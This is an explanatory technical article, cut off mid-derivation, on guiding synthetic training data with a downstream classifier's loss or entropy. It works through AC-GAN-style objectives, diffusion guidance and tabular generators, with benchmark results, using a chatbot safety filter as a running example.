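# Synthetic training data guided by a classifier's loss, and its effect on classifier robustness

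## What does it mean to guide synthetic data with a classifier's loss?

Synthetic training data are examples that one machine-learning model, the generator, produces to train another. Developers use them where real examples are rare, private or expensive to label. The generator usually has no information about the model that will learn from its data. With loss guidance, developers measure how wrong the learning model is on an example, or how much it improves after training on it, and use that measurement to train or steer the generator for the next batch.

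Suppose a company that runs a chatbot wants a filter for harmful requests. Its logs contain thousands of clearly innocent requests and a fair number of clearly harmful ones, but few borderline ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a crime novelist's about poisons. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes false alarms to this scarcity: a filter trained on few safe but sensitive requests learns shortcuts and then blocks harmless requests. The company can ask a language model to write a few thousand more borderline requests, and it can also use the filter's mistakes to determine what the language model writes.

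### The loss and the label

The filter is a classifier, a model that takes an input and gives a probability to each possible label. A classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs is called a safety classifier, or guardrail, and is typically much smaller than the model it protects. The cross-entropy loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If a request is harmless and the filter gives "allowed" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. At a probability of 0.1 the loss would be 2.303, and at 0.01 it would be 4.605. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the average loss over many labelled examples.

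Some methods use a measure related to the loss, the entropy of the classifier's output, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the labels. Entropy can be computed without knowing the right label. With two labels, it peaks at 0.693 when the probability is split evenly. Entropy and loss differ on confident mistakes. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.1, the loss is high, but the entropy is only 0.325 because the classifier has given the wrong label a probability of 0.9.

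The generator produces the examples, and the downstream classifier learns from them. A labelled synthetic example is a pair (x, y), where x is the text or image and y is its label. A human annotator looks at x and then chooses y, but a generator usually receives y as an instruction and produces an x to match. Sometimes the x it produces doesn't match. For example, a language model asked for a harmless question about medicines may write a harmful one, which then enters the training set labelled "allowed". This error is called a label flip. If the classifier correctly treats the question as harmful, its loss is high because the label is wrong. A hard example also has a high loss, but its label is correct. Much of the difficulty of loss guidance comes from being unable to distinguish label flips from hard examples by loss alone.

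### Generating blindly, filtering, guiding

Most synthetic data for guardrails come from blind generation, in which the guardrail plays no part. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025), for example, a language model receives a written policy with allowed and disallowed behaviours, writes safe and unsafe examples, and then rechecks its own labels. Blind generation can still help a lot when real data are scarce. In such cases, the survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains of 3 to 26 percentage points in accuracy or F1 (a score explained below) from adding 100 examples written by a GPT model.

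*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that, in tests on images of physical trauma, a larger share of synthetic images did not reliably improve the classifier. One likely reason is that the synthetic images were too easy to teach it much. Classifiers trained on real images had 11% to 45% higher recall on hand-picked synthetic images than on real ones, depending on the generation method.

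One remedy is to generate a large pool of examples, score each with the classifier and keep only the informative ones. This works, but a developer who keeps one example in ten has spent compute generating nine that are discarded. Guided generation aims to sample directly from the distribution that filtering would leave. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) steered an image generator towards examples with high classifier entropy. They reported that this took up to five times less compute than generating and pruning.

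### The generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones and teaching the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. The generator never trains on real images directly. It learns only from gradients passed back through the discriminator, which indicate which small changes would raise the discriminator's rating. A downstream classifier can supply a gradient in the same way.

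Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in image generation. During training, noise gradually covers real images and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over a few dozen steps. A class label or a text prompt sets the subject, and an outside signal can steer the image at each step.

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. They can write a whole training set for a text classifier from descriptions of the classes alone, according to *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026), but their output is often repetitive. Sampling less probable tokens adds variety, but according to *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse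 Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), it can also make the labels less accurate.

### Three signals

The downstream classifier assigns probability $p_\phi(y \mid x)$ to label $y$ on input $x$, and $g$ denotes the generator. Loss guidance comes in three forms.

Reward low loss, so that the generator produces examples the classifier gets right:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g(y)}\left[-\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\right]$$

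Reward high loss, so that it produces examples the classifier gets wrong, on condition that $x$ really belongs to $y$:

$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g(y)}\left[-\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Reward improvement, where $A(D)$ is the classifier after training on a generated dataset $D$, and $\Phi$ is its performance on real data held back for the purpose:

$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{D \sim g}\left[\Phi(A(D))\right]$$

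Suppose the generator has written two requests under the label "allowed", and the filter gives that label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. Rewarding low loss favours the first request, which probably has the right label and probably teaches the filter little. AC-GAN, an early image generator from *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016), works on this principle. Rewarding high loss favours the second request, which is either the borderline case the company wanted or a label flip. Rewarding high loss therefore depends heavily on the condition that the label is still correct, which the loss does not enforce.

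Rewarding improvement in the classifier targets the quantity the developer cares about. A mislabelled request should score badly, since a classifier trained on wrong labels tends to do worse on real data. But the direct approach needs a full round of training and evaluation to obtain one reward, and that reward covers the whole dataset without showing which examples earned it, as Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. They estimate that this could take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model. They instead use the metagradient, the gradient of the trained model's final performance with respect to the weight of each training example, which gives a separate reward for each example.

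### How the signal reaches the generator

The most direct method backpropagates a gradient through the classifier and then through the generator. In *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019) did this with a trained GAN whose parameters they kept fixed. They calculated how the classifier's highest class score would change with the latent code, shifted the code to lower that score, and repeated this until the image became difficult to classify. The method suits images, whose pixel values vary smoothly, but is harder to apply to text because an ordinary gradient cannot pass through the choice of a discrete token.

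Steering during sampling also leaves the generator's parameters untouched. A diffusion model removes noise by following an estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, add the classifier's feedback to that direction:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) + \gamma \, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \omega \, \nabla_x C(x, y)$$

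Here $\gamma$ sets how strongly the diffusion model's own class information steers the image, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the downstream classifier's criterion $C$ does. If $C$ is the classifier's loss, the last term equals $-\omega \, \nabla_x \log p_\phi(y \mid x)$. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) describes standard classifier guidance as a way to make an existing diffusion model produce a chosen class with little computation. That method adds the same kind of gradient with a plus sign, so it favours low loss instead of high loss. With African chameleons as the test class, a larger $\gamma$ gave typical, easily recognised animals, while a larger $\omega$ gave odder ones and eventually risked images that were no longer chameleons.

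Reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient through the example, which makes it a natural choice for text. The generator produces a batch of examples, the classifier scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Both Deng and colleagues and Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, use a safety classifier's loss as the reward. Such methods normally include a KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model. The penalty is meant to keep the generator from drifting toward odd text that happens to score well.

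The remaining route changes only the prompt. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model edits a text until a classifier assigns it a different label. Each new prompt includes the classifier's current prediction and percentage confidence, written in words. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes a coarser version, in which groups of similar failures seed new examples. The prompt can also carry the improvement signal. *Optimsyn* (2026) trains a model to write the rules for generation and rewards it by the estimated influence of the resulting examples on validation data. Rewriting the prompt is not by itself loss guidance. The guardrail system in *Fence* (2026) repeatedly revises its generator's prompt, but the feedback comes from a model that judges whether a sample looks real, not from the guardrail's errors.

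### Robustness, and the ways the loop goes wrong

Robustness has two meanings here. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that someone has altered or written on purpose to cause errors. For images, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) lets an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, and counts an image as correctly classified only if no permitted change causes an error. Text has no equally natural unit of change, so tests of safety classifiers use collections of disguised or reworded requests. Robustness to distribution shift is accuracy on natural inputs that differ from the training data, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to label sketches. Improving one kind of robustness does not necessarily improve the other. Gowal and colleagues note that earlier augmentation methods improved robustness to changes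 in an image's content but not to small pixel-level attacks.

Mode collapse means the generator produces only a small part of the variety it should. The term comes from GANs, where Shirvani describes it as producing near-identical samples, but it also happens in language models. In one run in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a generator of reasoning tasks shifted to very easy string-manipulation problems, and a single topic made up 99.9% of its valid output.

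Model collapse is the degradation that occurs over generations when generative models train on the output of earlier ones. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a single model keeps updating on text it has just written. Its output became almost entirely repetitive, scoring 0.99 on the paper's repetition measure. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the training text instead, the score was below 0.01. The damage in that experiment therefore came from the feedback, not from the text being synthetic. This matters for loss guidance because it is a feedback loop by design.

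Co-adaptation means that the generator and classifier adjust to each other's quirks, so their scores change without progress on the real task. *DecoEvo* (2026) gives a clear example from a related problem, in which one component answers questions and another writes the marking scheme. A higher mark can result from better answers or an easier scheme, and the mark alone does not show which.

### F1 and AUPR

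Plain accuracy is a poor guide when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the filter produces these results:

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless request | 40 | 860 |

Accuracy is 94%, but a filter that allowed everything would reach 90%. Precision, the share of blocked requests that really were harmful, is 80/120 = 0.67. Recall, the share of harmful requests that the filter blocked, is 80/100 = 0.80. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.73, and it is low whenever either is low.

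All of these numbers depend on a threshold, the probability of harm at which the filter starts to block. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold, because the curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. A perfect ranking of requests by harmfulness gives an AUPR of 1, and random scores would give about 0.10 on this test set, because about 10% of its requests are harmful.

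F1 and AUPR can move in opposite directions. When Ilin and colleagues removed suspect examples from their training data, F1 on ToxicChat, a public benchmark of chatbot prompts, rose from 0.49 to 0.59, while AUPR slipped from 0.442 to 0.434. The classifier made better decisions at its threshold but did not rank the prompts any better, so a developer who had already tuned the threshold might have seen little gain. AUPR also depends on the make-up of the test set. HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, so precision cannot fall below 1, and the same classifier had an AUPR of 1 there both before and after the cleaning.

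## What happens when the generator is rewarded for examples the classifier gets right?

Adding one term to the generator's training objective rewards it for examples on which the classifier has low loss. AC-GAN is the standard example. Its auxiliary classifier is used to train the generator, and a developer can train a separate downstream classifier on the finished data. The extra term makes the labels of generated examples more reliable, but it also rewards the generator for leaving out examples whose class is uncertain.

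### AC-GAN step by step

AC-GAN adds a class label to both halves of an ordinary GAN. The generator receives a label $c$ alongside its random noise $z$, and the discriminator returns a probability for each class as well as its verdict on realism. Two quantities measure how well the discriminator does, one for realism and one for class:

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real} \mid x_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake} \mid x_{\text{fake}})]$$

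$$L_C = \mathbb{E}[\log P(c \mid x_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(c \mid x_{\text{fake}})]$$

In Shirvani's notation, the discriminator is trained to increase $L_S + L_C$, where $L_S$ measures how well it tells real images from generated ones and $L_C$ measures how well it identifies their class. The generator is trained to increase $L_C - L_S$, so that its images pass for real and show the intended class. The two networks compete over $L_S$, but both are trained to increase $L_C$, and nothing in that term stops the images from becoming too easy to classify.

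A more stable version trains the classifier only on real images and multiplies the class term by a weight $\lambda$. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common practice.

Early accounts were favourable. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* reported excellent images and apparently steadier training, although it used 100 separate models, each covering ten of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The survey *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) credited the auxiliary classifier with reducing mode collapse. By contrast, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, cite a finding that AC-GAN tends to produce near-identical images within most classes as the number of classes grows.

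Both observations can be true. A generator that drew only dogs would have a high class loss whenever the label was "cat", so the class term discourages dropping a whole class, but it doesn't discourage drawing the same dog for every "dog" label.

### Why the class term narrows the output

Let $P$ be the distribution of real images and labels, and $Q$ the distribution of generated ones. An ideal classifier trained on real data returns the true probability $p(y \mid x) = p(x,y)/p(x)$. The generator's loss on one example is then $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which Hou and colleagues split into three parts:

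$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \log \frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} - \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - \log \frac{q(x,y)}{q(x)}$$

The terms in $q$ cancel, so the two sides are equal. Averaging over generated examples gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[-\log p(y \mid x)] = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(Q_{X,Y} \,\|\, P_{X,Y})}_{\text{mismatch of image-label pairs}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(Q_X \,\|\, P_X)}_{\text{mismatch of images alone}} + \underbrace{H_Q(Y \mid X)}_{\text{label uncertainty}}$$

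KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. The first term falls as generated image-label pairs come to resemble real pairs, which is what a developer wants. The second term has a minus sign, so it rewards images that differ from real ones, and the discriminator has to counteract this. The third term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about a generated image's label once the image is known. It is lowest when every image has only one plausible label.

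Real images often fit more than one class. Gong and colleagues note that the best classifier then available for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, reached 91.3% accuracy, which suggests that some classes overlap. A generator that reproduced the real data exactly would include those ambiguous images, which would raise its class loss.

A perfect discriminator would not solve this. AC-GAN's discriminator scores realism without using the intended label, so it can only check whether the generated images as a whole resemble the real ones. Gong and colleagues prove that even when the two sets match exactly, the class term is lowest if each image has the label to which the classifier assigns the highest probability. Each class then ends abruptly at the classifier's decision boundary. The original AC-GAN also trained its classifier on generated images, but Hou and colleagues show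 that this doesn't remove the problem, because training would still push a generator that already matched the real data away from it.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose each example is a single number $x$. Positive examples follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1, negative examples follow the same distribution centered at −1, and the two classes are equally common. The ideal classifier gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, so the loss on an example generated as positive is $\ln(1+e^{-2x})$.

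| $x$ | Probability of "positive" | Loss for the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 1.313 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |

The most typical positive example is at 1. An example at 3 is two standard deviations above the mean, so it is rare, but its loss is about one-fiftieth as large. The loss keeps falling as $x$ increases, so the gradient always points away from the boundary at 0. About 16% of real positives lie on the other side of that boundary, where the loss is highest.

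A generator that copied the two curves faithfully would have an average class loss of 0.356. A second generator that produced the same overall distribution of numbers, but labeled everything above 0 positive and everything below 0 negative, would have an average loss of 0.190. A discriminator that does not use labels could not distinguish it from the first. A third generator that produced only 3 for positives and −3 for negatives would have an average loss of 0.0025, and only the realism loss would penalize it.

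A downstream classifier trained on the data split at 0 would still put the boundary in the right place, but it would be far too confident near the boundary, because the data contain no positives at −0.5, where 27% of real examples are positive. The third generator's data don't determine the boundary, because any threshold between −3 and 3 separates them perfectly. A classifier with a threshold of 1.5 would make no training errors but would misclassify about 35% of real examples, compared with 16% for a threshold of 0.

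Gong and colleagues ran a similar test with three overlapping curves, and AC-GAN generated perfectly separated classes. They then used two groups of handwritten digits, one with equal numbers of 1s and 0s and the other with equal numbers of 2s and 0s, so a 0 could have come from either group. Half of the generated digits should have been 0s, but AC-GAN produced fewer and fewer as the researchers raised the weight of the class term from 0.5 to 3.

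### Turning the term down, or correcting it

The simplest remedy is to give the classification loss a small weight, $\lambda$. On CIFAR-100, Gong and colleagues found that AC-GAN needed a very small $\lambda$ to score well, and that its images still varied little within each class. Their main comparison, however, ran AC-GAN at a weight of 1, where its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, a distance between the statistics of real and generated images; lower is better) was 82.45, against 7.22 for their own method. Hou and colleagues used a weight of 0.2, the best they found for AC-GAN, and measured an FID of 11.24 on the same dataset. The two groups used different code and training settings, but the weight probably accounts for much of the difference between their AC-GAN scores.

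PacGAN, another partial fix, has the discriminator evaluate several images at once, which makes repetition easier to detect. When Gong and colleagues combined it with AC-GAN at the weight of 1, the FID fell from 82.45 to 20.94.

Gong and colleagues' method, TAC-GAN, removes the entropy term instead. It adds a twin classifier that trains only on generated images and learns $q(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given a generated image. Training rewards the generator when the first classifier recognises the intended class and penalises it when the twin does. An ideal twin adds exactly $-H_Q(Y \mid X)$ to the generator's loss, which cancels the entropy term. In the digit experiment, TAC-GAN kept the share of 0s close to one half at every weight.

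That still leaves the term $-\mathrm{KL}(Q_X \,\|\, P_X)$, which rewards the generator for samples that look unlike real data. Hou and colleagues blame this term for unstable training. In their runs, TAC-GAN diverged on two of three datasets and AC-GAN on all three, so they scored each method at its best point before any divergence.

ADC-GAN, an alternative to AC-GAN, gives a single classifier two labels for each class, such as "real cat" and "generated cat". The generator tries to raise the probability of "real cat" and lower that of "generated cat". With an ideal classifier, the ratio of the two probabilities equals $p(x,y)/q(x,y)$, and the generator's loss reduces to $\mathrm{KL}(Q_{X,Y} \,\|\, P_{X,Y})$ alone. If the generator in the bell-curve example produces positives near −0.5 half as often as they occur in the real data, the ratio there is 2. Producing another one then earns a reward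 of ln 2, or 0.693, whereas AC-GAN would impose a loss of 1.313.

Hou and colleagues measured FID separately within each class, which exposes a lack of variety that the overall figure can hide. They included PD-GAN, which has no classifier and gives the label to the discriminator instead, so that it judges image and label as a pair. Lower is better:

| Dataset | AC-GAN, weight 0.2 | TAC-GAN | ADC-GAN | PD-GAN |
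|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.67 | 56.67 | 40.45 | 48.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.06 | 79.59 | 49.24 | 51.15 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.04 | 95.48 | 63.05 | 66.23 |

The twin classifier improves only slightly on a well-tuned AC-GAN. ADC-GAN improves on it substantially, but PD-GAN achieves most of that gain without any class term. For a developer who wants varied images, removing the reward for low loss therefore works nearly as well as correcting it.

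A further test on CIFAR-100 measured the effect of the reward more directly, using precision and recall. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator's output covers. With one common form of the GAN loss, AC-GAN had the highest precision of the six methods tested, 0.758, but a recall of only 0.365. TAC-GAN had a precision of 0.757 and a recall of 0.602, while ADC-GAN had a precision of 0.739 and a recall of 0.702. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the gap in recall between AC-GAN (0.652) and ADC-GAN (0.688) was much smaller. That fits the derivation, since fewer classes usually mean less overlap and so fewer ambiguous images for the generator to leave out.

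The advantage of ADC-GAN is also less clear at scale. On ImageNet, Hou and colleagues compared it with BigGAN, a large generator of PD-GAN's type. ADC-GAN's FID was better with small training batches (11.65 against 16.36) but worse with large batches and equal training time (9.46 against 7.89). They had the resources for only one run in each setting.

Restoring the ambiguous region also has drawbacks. TAC-GAN scored lower than its classifier-free rival on an ImageNet measure that gives recognisable images higher scores, and Gong and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes produce images of the wrong class where classes overlap. A generator that is faithful to the real data has to produce images in this overlap, where label flips are most likely.

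### Tables of records

Companies that cannot share customer or patient data often generate synthetic tables instead. Each example is a row, and the typical mistake is a row whose values cannot occur together. *CTAB-GAN* (Zhao, Kunar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a female patient with prostate cancer.

The table-GAN system, described in *Data Synthesis based on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), uses a classifier to catch generated rows whose label doesn't fit their other values. The classifier trains on the real table and learns to predict the label column from the other columns. It then predicts the label of each generated row, and any gap between that prediction and the label in the row adds to the generator's loss. The discriminator can learn to spot some impossible rows by itself, but the paper reports that incorrect rows appeared without the classifier.

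CTAB-GAN keeps this classification loss and a second term from table-GAN, the information loss, which penalises differences in mean and standard deviation between real and generated rows. It also better encodes difficult columns, such as a mortgage column that mixes exact zeros for people without a mortgage with a range of positive amounts. Earlier generators produced values near zero, and even negative ones, instead of exact zeros.

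The classifier's loss compares only the target column with a prediction made from the other columns, so it detects fewer kinds of error than the prostate example suggests. If the target were income, an impossible pairing of sex and disease would affect the loss only to the extent that it changed the predicted income.

Unlike the image studies' scores, the tests of CTAB-GAN measure what a downstream classifier learns. Zhao and colleagues trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, such as decision trees and logistic regression, on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. They then removed parts of the system one at a time:

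| Dataset | F1 with full CTAB-GAN | Change without the classifier | Change without the information loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.704 | −0.010 | −0.037 |
| Covertype (forest type) | 0.532 | −0.018 | −0.184 |
| Credit (card fraud) | 0.710 | +0.011 | −0.177 |
| Intrusion (network attacks) | 0.842 | −0.031 | −0.437 |
| Loan | 0.803 | −0.044 | +0.028 |

Removing the classifier lowers F1 by an average of 0.018 over the five datasets, while removing the information loss lowers it by 0.161. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment three times but don't report the spread, so the changes of about 0.01 could be noise. They attribute the result on the credit data to its 30 numeric columns and one target, which they say leave little for the classifier to check.

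These results, measured on real test data, combine any gain from more consistent labels with any loss from missing boundary cases, and the net effect is slightly positive. The other terms in the objective may be part of the reason, since the information loss keeps the averages and spread of the generated rows close to those of the real ones.

The successor, which Zhao, Kunar and colleagues (2022), in *CTAB-GAN+*, describe, extends the idea to numeric targets such as house prices. Its downstream loss is

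$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,|\,l(G(z)) - C(f(G(z)))\,|\,\big]$$

where $l$ picks out the target value of a generated row, $f$ the remaining columns, and $C$ is a classifier or a regression model trained on real data. CTAB-GAN+ narrowed the accuracy gap between models trained on synthetic and on real data from 8.90 to 5.23 percentage points, and the F1 gap from 0.107 to 0.090.

It is unknown how much of that comes from the downstream loss, because the new ablations remove the improved column encoding and the new GAN loss but never the downstream loss. The results for numeric targets suggest that its share is small, since most of the improvement there came without it. The older CTAB-GAN ran those tasks without its auxiliary classifier, yet regression models trained on its synthetic data scored only 0.06 lower in $R^2$ (the share of variation a model explains) than models trained on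 real data, compared with 0.48 lower for table-GAN. CTAB-GAN+, which used feedback from a regression model, reduced the gap to 0.04.

Zhao and colleagues compared CTAB-GAN+ only with its predecessor and other GANs of its time, so their results don't establish how it would rank against the tabular generators of 2025 and 2026. Even if it outperformed them, that would be little evidence about the effect of loss guidance unless the test also included a version of the system without the downstream loss.

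A developer can also keep the generator's loss unchanged and use downstream performance to choose its settings. *A supervised generative optimization approach for tabular data* (Nakamura-Sakai, Hamad and colleagues, 2023) describes SC-GOAT, which trains a generator, trains a downstream model on its output, and uses that model's loss on real validation data to pick the next settings to try. It then chooses what share of the rows should come from each of four generators in the same way. This method favors easy rows only if they improve the downstream model.

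### When consistent labels are worth the lost cases

Rewarding the generator for examples the classifier gets right is worthwhile when classes barely overlap and the generator often gets labels wrong. Leaving an impossible medical record out of the training data, for example, does the classifier no harm. When the classes overlap, or when the generator's examples already match their labels well, the reward removes useful examples and has little benefit.

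The company with the chatbot filter is in the second position. Its filter is unreliable on borderline requests, such as the nurse's question about overdoses. A language model rewarded for low loss under that filter would learn to write requests about recipes and train times, which the filter already allows with confidence. The derivation assumed an ideal classifier, but this filter is not ideal. If it wrongly blocks the nurse's question, the reward does harm, because the generator would avoid the harmless requests that the filter gets wrong, and the filter would never be trained on the data that could correct it.

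An ordinary classifier gives a high loss to both the impossible record and the nurse's question. ADC-GAN's classifier also compares generated examples with real ones, and real nurses do ask about overdoses, so it could in principle tell the two apart. It can learn to do so only if the real data contain enough of these questions, and the company began generating data because its logs had so few.

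## Does it help to generate the examples the classifier finds hard?

Rewarding high loss instead of low loss pushes the generator towards the classifier's decision boundary. The generator then earns the most reward for the borderline cases that AC-GAN leaves out, but also for images that don't show the intended class. In several image experiments the gains have outweighed this risk, most clearly for classes with few real examples. These experiments use a diffusion model pretrained on a very large collection of images, and most keep its parameters frozen.

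### Steering a frozen diffusion model

A classifier trained on clean photographs is unreliable on an image that is still mostly noise. Standard classifier guidance therefore trains a separate classifier on noisy images, but then the feedback no longer comes from the model the developer wants to improve. Newer methods estimate the finished image at each denoising step and run the original classifier on that estimate.

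At step $t$ the noisy image $x_t$ is a weighted sum of a clean image and random noise, where $\xi_t$ sets the weight of the clean part. The diffusion model predicts the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y)$, and subtracting it gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_{0,t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\xi_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y)}{\sqrt{\xi_t}}$$

The current classifier $f_\phi$ scores this estimate, for example by the entropy $H$ of its output. The gradient of the score with respect to $x_t$ then joins the usual denoising direction:

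$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) + \omega\, \nabla_{x_t} H\big(f_\phi(\hat{x}_{0,t})\big)$$

With the guidance strength $\omega$ at 0, this is ordinary sampling. A larger $\omega$ produces images that leave the classifier less certain.

Hayden, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion*, examined why a classifier that has never seen noisy images can guide image generation. The diffusion model's estimates of the clean image looked like natural images within the first 10% of the denoising steps, while the partly denoised images kept visible noise for about 90% of the steps.

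### Loss or entropy

The formula approximates sampling from a reweighted distribution, in which each image's original probability is multiplied by $e^{\omega H}$. If the score is the loss instead of the entropy, the multiplier is $p_\phi(y \mid x)^{-\omega}$. For a classifier with two labels and $\omega = 1$, the two multipliers are:

| Probability the classifier gives the intended label | Multiplier with loss | Multiplier with entropy |
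|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The loss has no upper limit, so guiding generation by it most strongly favours images that the classifier confidently assigns to a class other than the intended one. Many of these images really do belong to the other class and are therefore mislabelled. Guiding generation by entropy avoids many of the mislabelled images, but it also misses hard examples that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

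In their 2023 work on imbalanced data, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared the two. They used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 115,800 training images spread unevenly over 1,000 classes, from 1,280 images in the largest class to 5 in the smallest. They trained a classifier on the real images, generated enough images to bring every class up to 1,300, and retrained from scratch on both. They also tested a hardness score, which measures how far an image lies from the average of its class in the classifier's internal representation. "Rare classes" below means those with fewer than 20 real images, and coverage measures how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones reproduce:

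| Guidance | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes | FID | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 54.8% | 13.6 | 0.72 |
| Loss | 62.2% | 54.8% | 18.5 | 0.64 |
| Hardness score | 57.7% | 56.6% | 10.8 | 0.82 |
| Entropy | 65.7% | 57.7% | 21.4 | 0.61 |

Entropy guidance raised overall accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Loss guidance raised it by 2.0 points and did not improve accuracy on the rare classes. That is consistent with the arithmetic above, although the paper doesn't test that explanation. Ranking the four datasets by FID, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by overall accuracy, so a developer who chose the dataset with the best FID would have got the lowest overall accuracy.

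In all four rows, the generator's prompt also includes a real image, chosen at random from the class's training images, along with the class name. The researchers randomly delete parts of the image's numerical description to make the output more varied. Adding these deletions raised accuracy on the rare classes from 49.5% to 54.8%, a larger gain than adding entropy guidance afterwards produced.

### Keeping up with the classifier

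The 2023 method uses feedback from the classifier only once. Deliberate Practice (Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses it throughout training and trains the classifier only on synthetic images. Training starts on images generated without guidance, because an untrained classifier can't provide useful feedback. Whenever accuracy on a real validation set stops improving, the diffusion model generates a new batch of images using entropy guidance from the current classifier. The batch is added to the training set, and training resumes.

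The repetition matters because the set of hard images changes. The researchers followed images that the classifier got wrong when those images were added to the training set, and found that it had made fewer errors on them earlier in training. The images generated for "school bus" also changed, from buses in odd colours early on to buses with unusual shapes or seen from unusual angles later.

On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, they compared Deliberate Practice with an unguided set generated before training. Every classifier trained for the same number of steps:

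| Synthetic training images | Unguided | Deliberate Practice |
|---|---|---|
| about 130,000 | 59.4% | 62.7% |
| about 260,000 | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| about 400,000 | 61.9% | 66.9% |
| about 2 million | 62.2% | 68.5% |
| 3 to 4 million | 62.3% | 68.9% |

A classifier trained on 128,000 images from Deliberate Practice slightly outperformed one trained on 4 million unguided images. On the full ImageNet, 640,000 Deliberate Practice images gave 47.9% accuracy, against 45.6% for 13 million unguided ones. Deliberate Practice still has diminishing returns. Increasing its data from 1.3 million to 13 million images raised accuracy there only from 50.2% to 51.2%.

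An ablation shows that the gain comes from the guidance, not the schedule. With the same loop and the same final amount of data, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 61.6% without guidance ($\omega = 0$), and 66.7%, 68.0% and 66.9% at guidance strengths of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. The validation set was used in deciding when to add data and how strong to make the guidance, which could have inflated these scores. But accuracy was about one percentage point higher on the real ImageNet-100 training images, which were not used in training.

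### Why informative examples change the scaling law

A scaling law describes how accuracy grows with the amount of training data. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues analyse a simple case in which selecting examples changes that curve. Each input is a random vector $x$, and its true label is the sign of $w_0^\top x$. An existing classifier $w_s$ selects the examples near its own boundary, those with $|w_s^\top x| \le \xi$ for some threshold $\xi$, and a new linear classifier trains on them. As the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow in a fixed ratio, the new classifier's test error approaches

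$$\Phi\left(-\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{\nu_0 - m_0^2}}\right)$$

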